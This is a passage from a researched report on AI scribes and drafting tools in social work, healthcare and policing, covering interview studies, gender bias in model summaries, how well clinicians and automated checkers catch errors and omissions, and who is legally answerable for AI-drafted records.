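Some employers have designed their tools to prevent this. One told Rothera and Macdonald that its tool always leaves the analysis section of a home-visit note blank, so the social worker has to write it. Another system lets workers tag moments during a visit, such as a child's reaction or the state of the home, and when they edit the transcript, it prompts them to describe what they saw. The tags address the same gap as in police drafts, because a recording of a home visit doesn't capture a child flinching or an empty fridge.

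### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The main study of these tools in use is *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. It drew on 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal-advice organisation for social care. Oliver Bruff, an institute researcher, told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The others were managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and academia.

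Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others saved only two or three minutes now and then. One social worker used the time saved to message children about their day at school, beyond the contact the law required. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* mentions an interviewee who could see four times as many people a month.

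The employer's aims affected who benefited. In one council, which adopted AI to clear a backlog, social workers got through more cases but still worked long hours and felt that their time with people was no better. In another, which bought it to improve work-life balance, social workers could log off at five.

Interviewees, including some who had benefited most from the tools, also described errors. The most serious was a draft describing signs of suicidal thinking in a client who had never mentioned it. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before the note went into the council's system. If it had stayed, later readers could have treated it as a known risk when deciding how to respond to the client. The tool may have added it because notes about people in distress often include a line on suicide risk, much as clinical scribes wrote physical examinations into notes on phone calls.

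Drafts also contained smaller errors, such as wrong names. One interviewee had seen someone's cat discussed in a child's file, and Bruff described drafts that included pets or the weather when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child.

Several social workers also disliked the tone, which one called "very academic and very formal". Another called the way her tool referred to children horrific and spent a lot of time correcting it. In an invented example, a seven-year-old says, "I hide in the bath when Dad does the big voice," and the draft reads "The child reports distress in response to paternal verbal conflict." The draft leaves out where the child hides, which the next visitor might need to know, and the child's own words, which could matter to the child as an adult. A social worker checking for factual errors might still accept it.

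Interviewees accepted responsibility for the finished text, but they varied widely in how carefully they checked it. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting a draft into the system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. None thought errors had got into their own records, but some had seen likely AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or people may find it easier to spot errors in a colleague's file than in their own.

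Councils' rules also vary. Some ban the tools for statutory assessments (those required by law), while others encourage their use there as long as the worker reviews the draft. Some police forces don't allow AI transcription in meetings they attend with social workers and children.

These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers had only social workers' accounts and nothing to check the notes against. Most interviewees had used the tools, and many of their colleagues may not want to use them. In Dumfries and Galloway, where use is voluntary, the council trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. Estimates of time saved are also uncertain, as the police trial of Draft One showed.

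The interviews also can't show whether AI notes are better or worse than the ones they replace. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools, used responsibly, may match or improve on a stretched social worker's own notes. Morgan admits that his notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. Councils' evaluations don't settle whether AI notes are better, because they mostly measure hours saved.

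### Social Work England's research

Social Work England, the profession's regulator in England, commissioned two studies that took place in spring 2025. The first, by the Open University, reviewed 119 articles and 44 reports and found little empirical evidence about social work itself, according to Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. The second, by Rothera and Macdonald, combined interviews and focus groups with a survey that 155 social workers answered.

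In that survey, 40% of respondents had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24% had used generative AI without being directed to. The survey was voluntary, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so both figures may be too high. But focus groups suggested that social workers are reluctant to admit unapproved use, which would lower the second figure.

Respondents were more confident about AI as a writing aid than as an aid to judgement. While 69% agreed that it could improve the quality and consistency of records, only 46% thought it could help identify needs and risks earlier. In one team that had piloted AI, supervisors approved reports with fewer revisions. The reports may have been better or may only have read better, and as with the police supervisors, approval alone doesn't show which.

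Some of the strongest support came from neurodivergent social workers. One with dyslexia said AI let them express what they meant. Another could look at people during visits instead of taking notes, and a child said this made the visit better. Rothera and Macdonald also warn that a model's standard style can obscure the voices of both the social worker and the person the record is about. For a worker who finds writing hard, though, an edited draft may be closer to what they meant than what they would have written alone.

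A practice leader described the closest thing to an audit in the research. Their team reviewed 20 cases in which staff had used generative AI, and some of the records lacked critical information. Rothera and Macdonald don't report how many records or what was missing, and 20 cases would be too few to estimate a rate. But a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the page looks out of place.

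### The same notes about a man and a woman

A summary may also omit different things for different people. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested this using real records from a London council. Rickman made two versions of each text, identical except for the person's gender, and had the same models summarise both. Men and women may have different needs, so differences between summaries of their original records would not necessarily show that the models treated gender differently.

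The underlying idea is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a change of gender alone should not change the output:

P(summary | these facts, man) = P(summary | these facts, woman)

The texts were "pen portraits", in which social workers describe an older person's needs. Rickman left out texts that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and texts over 500 words, which were too long for his computer's memory. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote the gender-swapped versions, and software checked that each matched the original in length, sentence by sentence. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

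Four models summarised each version at six maximum lengths, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The other two were small 2024 models that anyone can download, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. Rickman counted how often the summaries used words from lists of health terms, with these results for the newer models:

| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
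|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. The older models showed some differences, mostly in which facts they included.

Gemma's average gap is small. Each model wrote 3,702 summaries per gender, so the physical-health figures mean one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. The significance tests on these counts also treat each word as independent, although every text produced six summaries per model and gender. Rickman applied a stricter test to individual words, counting a difference only if a second analysis that compared versions of the same text confirmed it. Among the differences that passed, Gemma used "unable"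 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "despite" 478 times for men and 753 for women.

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both statements could be true, since someone with poor mobility may still wash and dress unaided, but a manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

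Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had named a condition missing from the original text, so invented facts do not explain the differences. Gemma's summaries of women mostly left out or softened facts that its summaries of men stated. A social worker is unlikely to notice this, because they see only one version. Parker similarly argues that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a false statement.

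The study doesn't show that the tools councils use have this bias. They may run on other models, and they usually work from conversations, whereas Rickman's models summarised text that social workers had already written. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. Rickman says in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that he found the problem in one model. Llama 3's result doesn't show that it is free of bias in general, since another study he cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

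The study also did not measure decisions about care. Nobody has shown that women would receive less care because of such summaries, and an assessment in person may correct the first impression. Researchers could test for an effect by randomly giving care managers one version of each summary and asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care they would offer.

### What the public and service users think

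Meers and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,102 carers in England to study how fair people think these tools are. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a social worker's needs assessment. In one version, the social worker typed notes and reviewed them. In another, AI summarised a recording, and the social worker checked and corrected the summary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

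The table shows net agreement with four statements about the process, meaning the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Saw Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

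Carers rated checked AI notes about as fair as typed ones on six of the nine measures. These include the first two rows, where the small leads for AI are not statistically significant. Carers rated checked AI notes significantly lower on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. They rated unchecked AI notes much lower on nearly every measure.

Carelessness, rather than AI, may explain part of that last result, because no version of the experiment described a social worker relying on typed notes without reviewing them. The checked version described a thorough review, but the Ada Lovelace interviews suggest that real checks are sometimes a two-minute read. The experiment doesn't show how carers would rate such a quick check.

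The carers also wrote comments, which Meers and colleagues sorted into four attitudes. Enthusiasts expected more accurate notes and more attentive social workers, while pragmatists had doubts but thought the technology was inevitable in an overstretched service. Resistant carers often accepted AI elsewhere but not in social care, which they saw as depending on human contact. Most people were cautious adopters, Meers told the webinar. One wrote that "AI can record, but it doesn't have feelings." This group would accept the tools with a human check and clear consent, and often wanted the person assessed to be able to see and correct the summary.

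The sample was not representative of the public, and the carers were judging a story about someone else. Only 10% had received a needs assessment themselves, though about half cared for someone who had. There is much less direct evidence from people whose records AI has helped to write. Rothera and Macdonald invited existing groups of parents, carers and young people to take part, but only one was able to respond in time.

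Most of what researchers know about service users' reactions therefore comes from social workers, who report few objections. Bruff's interviewees described some exceptions. Some children were uncomfortable because the device reminded them of being recorded in police interviews, and some social workers would not use it with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. It was also hard to have a meaningful conversation about consent in a crisis.

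A lack of objections is weak evidence of approval when the person asking also influences what help the family gets. In Dumfries and Galloway, the people who refused recording were parents and carers, not children. Morgan thinks children may be more likely to go along with it because of the imbalance of power. For meetings in the council's offices, such as those that plan a child's care, staff tell people about the recording but don't ask for consent, because the council relies on its public duties as the legal basis.

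## Does review before signing catch the errors?

Hospitals, police forces and councils all try to catch errors in AI drafts by having a person read the draft before it becomes a record. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulation where primary-care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They overlooked incorrect information and omissions about equally often.

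A doctor who uses a scribe was in the room for the conversation, so the catch rate for clinical notes may be higher. But *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, points out that the published studies of these tools measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. Review is a safeguard only if clinicians actually do it and are good at it, and the paper finds little evidence on either.

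Earlier research on drafted replies mostly took review for granted. A 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, by researchers at Mass General Brigham, concluded that drafts could reduce doctors' work as long as a clinician reviewed each one before sending it, according to TechTarget. The researchers thought clinicians were needed to add instructions for the patient. To do that, a clinician has to notice what a draft lacks, which is probably the harder part of reviewing.

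### Why a draft is hard to check

Omissions are harder to catch in review than false statements. Suppose the draft about the woman who fell in her kitchen wrongly says that she takes a blood thinner. The doctor can check that against her medication list. If the draft instead leaves out her daughter's remark that she has been dizzy for weeks, nothing on the page prompts the doctor to look for it. To notice the gap, the doctor has to recall the whole consultation, which is a large part of the work of writing the note.

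A clinician's memory of the visit also fades. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania in which one clinician wrote that the drafted history needed review "almost immediately", while the visit was still fresh. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at the University of California, Davis who assessed a sample of their own drafts did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

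Fluent text makes errors harder to see. Reviewers appear to be much better at correcting ordinary speech recognition than text from a language model. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so the reader notices it. A language model tends to produce a sentence that reads well even when the audio is unclear. In the census of AI scribes, an inaudible answer about allergies became a clearly stated aspirin allergy.

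Readers also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists it among the reasons clinicians miss errors in drafts, along with complacency and a lack of time and training to check facts.

### "Not completely wrong"

The clearest evidence on how doctors edit drafts comes from *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o, and the third could change the draft only by typing instructions to the model. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced.

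The doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). In group discussions afterwards, they said they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong", and one said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." Another doctor left a draft telling patients they could wash their hair after a week, although he tells his own patients to wait two weeks.

The doctors did catch some plain mistakes. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two are enough under local anaesthetic. But they mostly cut text and added new content to only 14 answers.

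Doctors took about as long to edit a draft as to write an answer from scratch. Writing from scratch took an average of 52.0 seconds per answer, and working from an editable draft took 27.9, but the drafts that doctors changed took 50.2. Nearly all the time saved therefore came from drafts they left unchanged, on which they spent about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read 60 words once, but not to think much about what the draft leaves out.

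Even so, the raters found the answers from both draft conditions more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those doctors wrote unaided. They judged 14 of the unaided answers harmful, compared with seven that started from an editable draft and five revised by instruction. The unaided answers averaged 90 characters, and a reply that short can be harmful because of what it omits. Light checking of a good draft can therefore leave the patient better off than a hurried answer with no draft, but these results don't show that the checking catches errors.

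*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports another simulation, which compared texts before and after doctors edited them. An experimental system called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, then wrote notes and messages for a primary-care doctor to approve. The doctors often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the proposed diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits.

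Clinicians seem to filter out obvious errors when they choose which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in drafted replies. Drafts that clinicians used had 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the comparison drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle, such as not telling the patient to seek urgent care or what to do if symptoms got worse. This seems to conflict with the planted-error simulation, where doctors caught omissions about as often as wrong facts. The simulation is more reliable on that point because Biro and colleagues knew which errors they had planted, while the checker could count only the errors it found.

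### How often clinicians sign drafts unchanged

The best figures from live notes come from the Davis pilot, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of those notes. The doctors left 14.9% of the 960 unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The doctors also assessed 356 drafts for errors. They found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3% of them, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when nobody had proposed it. Taylor and colleagues didn't match these errors to the edits, but if unedited notes were as likely as others to contain one, about eight notes in a thousand would have gone into the record unedited with a serious error. The true figure could be lower, because a serious error should prompt an edit. But doctors may also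 have edited some notes and left the serious error in place.

A doctor may have read a note even if they didn't edit it. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they could have signed far more than 14.9% unchanged without harm. Most of their editing must have been for reasons other than correcting errors.

Clinicians' edits depend on what the draft lacks. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors who used a scribe for 248 patients added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. At least half of the notes therefore kept every word the model had written. Removing an invented symptom requires deleting or replacing text, so either invented content was uncommon in these drafts or doctors often missed it, and nobody can tell which without recordings.

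Editing time doesn't settle the question either. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same clinicians in 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in the AI-assisted notes but spent about the same time actively editing (a median difference of 0.17 minutes). They may have used the time they saved on typing to check the draft. But the measure started only at the first keystroke or click in the text and ignored any gap of more than a minute without keyboard or mouse activity, so it might have missed most of the time a doctor spent sitting still and reading the draft carefully. For ordinary notes, it also left out the time spent composing the first version, so it can't show the full saving from a draft.

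Other pilots did save time, though checking the notes used up some of it. In the Pennsylvania pilot, time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment, but the notes got about a fifth longer, so reviewers had more to read. One clinician there wrote that checking and correcting took at least as long as charting had before. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 doctors at Stanford, who made 45 comments about putting the note together, 36 of them negative. All 16 of their comments about mental effort were positive, though. One doctor didn't know whether the scribe saved time but said it reduced anxiety.

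No published study seems to have followed the same clinicians' edits over a long period, so it is unclear whether they edit less as they get used to a tool. Use can grow. In the emergency departments, clinicians who had tried the scribe used it for a median of 16% of their notes during the main study. About a year after the rollout, 77% of active users relied on it for more than 40% of their notes. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching the share of unedited notes as a sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. A rise could also mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have learned to speak in a way that suits the software. A hospital would have to compare some of the signed notes with recordings to tell these explanations apart.

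### Why clinicians edit

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, why they change drafts. Nearly all had recorded more than 50 visits with the AI scribe. The researchers showed them real examples of edits and asked what would have prompted each one.

Correcting mistakes was the least common reason for editing, with 17 of the 30 people mentioning the accuracy of the record. Twenty-six mentioned making the note shorter or more professional, 25 mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements. These are counts of people, not edits, and someone may correct errors without mentioning it. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a heavily edited note has been checked for errors, because a doctor can rewrite half the sentences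 for style and leave a wrong dose in place.

Clinicians often described catching mistakes that only someone in the room could catch. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another included a conversation with a nurse who had come in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order. Clinicians also restored uncertainty that the drafts had left out. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one said. A supervisor reading the drafts later could not have noticed any of these errors.

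Clinicians find some omissions. Several said they regularly add "pertinent negatives", the symptoms a patient doesn't have that help rule out a diagnosis. Medical training gives doctors a mental list of these for each complaint, so they can check the draft for each item. The list doesn't include details like a daughter's passing remark about dizziness, so it doesn't help doctors notice when the draft leaves one out.

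### Aids for the reader

Designers have proposed several ways to help the reviewer, but tests of whether they help people catch more errors are hard to find.

Linking each sentence of the draft to the matching audio would make a doubtful statement quick to check. But the reader would have to doubt the statement first, and the links would not reveal omitted facts. A transcript that highlighted the passages the draft didn't use would show what the model left out, but most of the highlighted text would be small talk, and reading it would take time. Recordings in the 14 emergency departments averaged 5.9 minutes, so listening to one in full would take longer than the roughly two minutes the Pennsylvania clinicians saved per appointment.

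Some tools, such as Axon's police-report software, can force the user to edit the text. The Irvine interviews suggest that people could easily meet such a requirement by changing only the style.

Highlighting risky details, such as doses, allergies and which side of the body is affected, has a better rationale, since the errors in the scribe census were concentrated in allergies and medication. It would work better if the software displayed these fields even when it had nothing to put in them. A doctor who had discussed allergies with the patient could see that "Allergies: not discussed" was wrong, but could easily miss the error if the note didn't mention allergies at all. However, readers may trust everything that isn't highlighted, as the most skilled mammogram readers may have done with their computer aid.

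### Automated checkers

An automated checker is a second language model that reads the draft alongside the transcript or the patient's record and flags problems. These checkers now do well at judging the statements in a draft. In one test that Fox and colleagues cite in their census, a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

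Their companion paper tests whether checkers also notice what a note omits. The team built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, such as an allergy, and in 202 they added or altered one. They measured how often a checker scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of a checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The checker the team runs in production scored 0.52 on omissions.

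Checking is harder in real use because there is no error-free version of the note to compare with. When researchers told AI checkers to look for missing information and answer yes or no, the checkers flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and about 32% of the error-free notes. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and using software to optimise the prompt did not fix this. A checker from a second model family did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the error-free ones, but it was still much worse at detecting omissions than wrong statements.

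A model tends to miss omissions for much the same reason a human reader does, since an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript. It did better when asked about specific facts instead of whether anything was missing. The model first lists the facts established in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note, as a doctor does with pertinent negatives. One version, which works in separate steps, caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. Its flags name the missing fact, so the reader can fix the gap at once. Another version uses a single request and caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost for a single note.

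Both versions fail when a fact disappears from its main place but is still mentioned in passing elsewhere. For example, a note might omit a finding from the examination section but refer to it in the conclusion. This is probably common, because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place.

### One hundred notes with thirty errors

Suppose 100 notes contain 30 errors, with no more than one in each note. That is close to the scribe census rate of one note in three, and 100 notes is just under three weeks' work for an average clinician in the Pennsylvania pilot. If the clinician catches errors at the rates found in the planted-error simulation, between 20 and 23 remain in the record. To leave only three, the clinician would have to catch 90%.

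The next estimate adds a checker. It assumes that half the errors are wrong statements and half are omissions, and that the clinician catches 30% of each kind. For omissions, it uses the best detection rate above, 36.9%. For wrong statements, it uses 51.3%, the share a checker found in texts that doctors had labelled for errors, with 10% false alarms. That figure may be too low because the checker had no transcript to compare with. The estimate also assumes that the clinician corrects every real error the checker flags, and that the checker is no worse at finding the errors the clinician missed than at finding errors in general.

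| Who checks | Wrong statements left | Omissions left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Clinician alone | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Checker's flags alone | 7.3 | 9.5 | about 17 |
| Clinician and checker | 5.1 | 6.6 | about 12 |

The checker would also raise false alarms on up to 11 of the 70 notes without errors, compared with about 13 correct flags. Nearly half of its warnings could therefore be wrong, and a busy clinician might start dismissing them. If the clinician acted on only half of the correct flags and stopped looking for other errors, about 23 errors would remain, slightly more than with no checker.

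The 30% figure is the least certain here because it comes from replies to messages, not from notes on visits the doctor had just finished. A hospital could measure its own rate by planting errors in a small share of drafts, recording which ones clinicians correct, and having the software remove the rest before the note is filed. Unlike the obvious errors Axon's software plants in police drafts, these would have to resemble real ones, such as a left knee in place of a right one or a missing allergy.

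## Who is answerable for the text?

Some errors survive review, so someone eventually has to answer for a signed record that is wrong. Being answerable can mean four things. Authorship concerns who chose the words. Professional duty is what a licensing body expects of the person who signs. Legal liability determines who pays if the record causes harm. The fourth is a duty to explain and correct the record, because the person it describes may want to know where a sentence came from and have it changed.

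When a doctor wrote a note herself, she chose the words, was professionally responsible for them and could usually explain them, though her employer or insurer might pay any compensation. An AI draft divides these roles. If a model wrote "fall after tripping on a mat" in the note on the woman who fell in her kitchen, the doctor who signed it has the professional duty, an insurer would probably pay for any harm, and there may be nobody who can tell the patient why the note mentions tripping.

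### What the signer and the employer owe

Professional bodies mostly hold the signer responsible for the whole text. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, requires clear, accurate and legible records and makes no exception for text that software wrote. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, tells doctors the same about notes from transcription software, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. The society also asks the NHS and regulators for robust guidance in *AI scribe tools could be a gamechanger* (2026). In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards held in 2024 that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the care.

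The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI but expects them to verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. A lawyer can check a case citation by looking it up, but checking a summary of a client meeting requires a recording or a clear memory of the meeting.

Social Work England's professional standards require accurate records that document how the social worker reached a decision. An AI-written analysis could be accurate and still not document this, because it gives reasons the social worker may never have considered.

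None of these rules defines an adequate review. Reviews among the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees ranged from a two-minute skim to a line-by-line check, and either might be accepted as adequate until something goes wrong. A disciplinary panel would by then know which sentence was false, which makes the mistake look easier to spot than it was.

Employers' duties are newer and vaguer. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the medicines regulator to hospital and regional leaders, states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving whatever a scribe generates before relying on it for patient care. Boards should make sure that staff are trained, people know how to report incidents, and someone monitors risks such as automation bias. Their contracts with vendors should include rights to audit the product and to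 deal with changes, including updates to the AI model. But the letter doesn't specify how much time users should have for checking, though employers control that time much more than clinicians do.

### American laws on AI in health records

Texas and California have laws on clinicians' review of AI-generated text. The Texas law, SB 1188, took effect in September 2025 and applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record. They must review records created with AI to the state medical board's standards and tell patients that they use AI. It is unclear how far the law covers ordinary AI-drafted notes, because an AI scribe that only summarises a conversation isn't obviously a diagnostic tool.

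California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients about their clinical information, not notes. A clinic that uses generative AI to write such a message must include a notice and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The eye doctors in India who edited drafted answers left about three-quarters of them unchanged, and under this rule a clinic could send such replies without a notice. California's legislators treated a clinician's review as a substitute for telling the patient, which makes sense only if the review is a real check.

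In November 2025 a patient brought a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, a local hospital group. He alleges that it used an AI scribe to record his appointment without asking him, and that his notes contained a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. Reviewers could easily skip such a statement.

If he is right, the sentence could have come from a template or from the model, because many notes contain one like it. A doctor checking the medical content has little reason to stop at such a line. But a hospital would normally use a line like this to show that a patient consented. In this dispute, a recording of the start of the visit would be much better evidence than the note.

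### What happens to the first draft of a police report

California has the more detailed of two state laws on AI in police reports. The governor signed it in October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), and it has been in force since January 2026 as California's *Penal Code section 13663*. Any report written even partly with AI must contain a notice and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The force must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

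Utah's simpler law requires forces to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on records made with it (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The author must also certify the record's accuracy, and the law took effect in May 2025, according to *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A 2026 bill from the same sponsor would require forces to publish their policies and how they use certain AI settings (Utah Legislature, 2026). If those settings included the one that deliberately inserts errors into drafts, residents could see which forces leave it off, as Heber City did.

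The first draft matters most in cross-examination, when a lawyer questions the other side's witness and, as a standard technique, compares their testimony with what they wrote earlier. Suppose the officer in the hypothetical bar fight searched the accused man without having heard the bystander mention a bottle, but the report reads "a witness stated that he had a bottle". The report makes the search look justified.

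Without the draft, the defence lawyer has only the report and the footage. The lawyer can play the bystander's words but can't show whether the officer or the model put them in the report. If asked, the officer can only answer from memory, perhaps a year later. If the force kept the draft, the lawyer can show that the sentence came word for word from the model, then ask when the officer first learned about the bottle.

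A kept draft can also help the officer. If the model turned the defendant's "yeah" into a confession and the officer deleted the confession, the draft would be good evidence that the officer checked the text and corrected it in the defendant's favour.

Police have a serious argument for deleting drafts. The model may write things the officer never believed, and a lawyer could present the officer's edits as a change of story. Axon's product manager was presumably thinking of this when he spoke of "disclosure headaches". Under California law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. A lawyer therefore can't treat a false confession in the draft as something the officer once said, but the law doesn't expressly stop the lawyer from using the draft to show what the officer read before signing.

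EFF supported the law so that judges, defence lawyers and auditors could see who wrote which part, and has accused the companies of building the technology to hide this. In the press release from California Senate District 7, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

The law still leaves gaps. It covers only the first draft, although an officer may ask for another at a different length or with a different charge. The log needn't include the officer's answers to the tool's questions or the version of the model. The notice is the same whether AI wrote one sentence or all of them. The law's definition of AI covers tools that draft from footage or an officer's dictation, so inline suggestions in a report the officer types seem to fall outside it.

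A sentence that is the same in the draft and the report also doesn't show whether the officer thought about it. Comparing the two texts is better evidence of who wrote the words than of whether the officer did their duty.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device in Britain

Police-report laws regulate the finished record and the force that holds it, while medical-device law regulates the product and so can place duties on the vendor. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which products medical-device law covers. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) addresses whether that law covers AI scribes.

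Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA infers from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. A tool isn't a device if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation, drafts a letter, or suggests billing and diagnosis codes for conditions someone named aloud, all for a clinician to review. A tool that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a device.

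In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes work identically, but one maker advertises that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Only that product counts as a medical device. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that regulation may depend on marketing rather than on what the tool does. It points out that scribes also interpret a conversation and decide what matters in it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a related incentive, since a vendor that calls its scribe a passive transcriber avoids a regulatory process that a vendor claiming clinical benefits must go through.

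The MHRA doesn't accept a disclaimer from a vendor whose advertising implies medical use, and it also considers what the product does. But it treats invented content as a malfunction that doesn't, by itself, change a product's purpose. Two products in the scribe census wrote a physical examination into the note of a phone call, and under this approach that error alone doesn't make them medical devices.

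The practical loss from the decision may be modest, because the old rule did not require an independent test of whether the notes were right. According to the college, the NHS previously required scribe suppliers on its approved list to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest risk class. Manufacturers usually declare Class I status themselves, and an outside body has to certify only products in Class IIa or above. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission, which the MHRA set up in 2025, found that self-declaration leaves little known about the risks of many products.

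The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in the NHS in England, announced on 6 August that it would investigate AI scribes in hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). Its findings may explain how errors get into records, but HSSIB doesn't assign blame or liability.

### When patients find the errors

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches that the tools were putting errors into their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) covers a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts that people sent in. One patient, who works in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and got it corrected, but was told it was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, found that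 the notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

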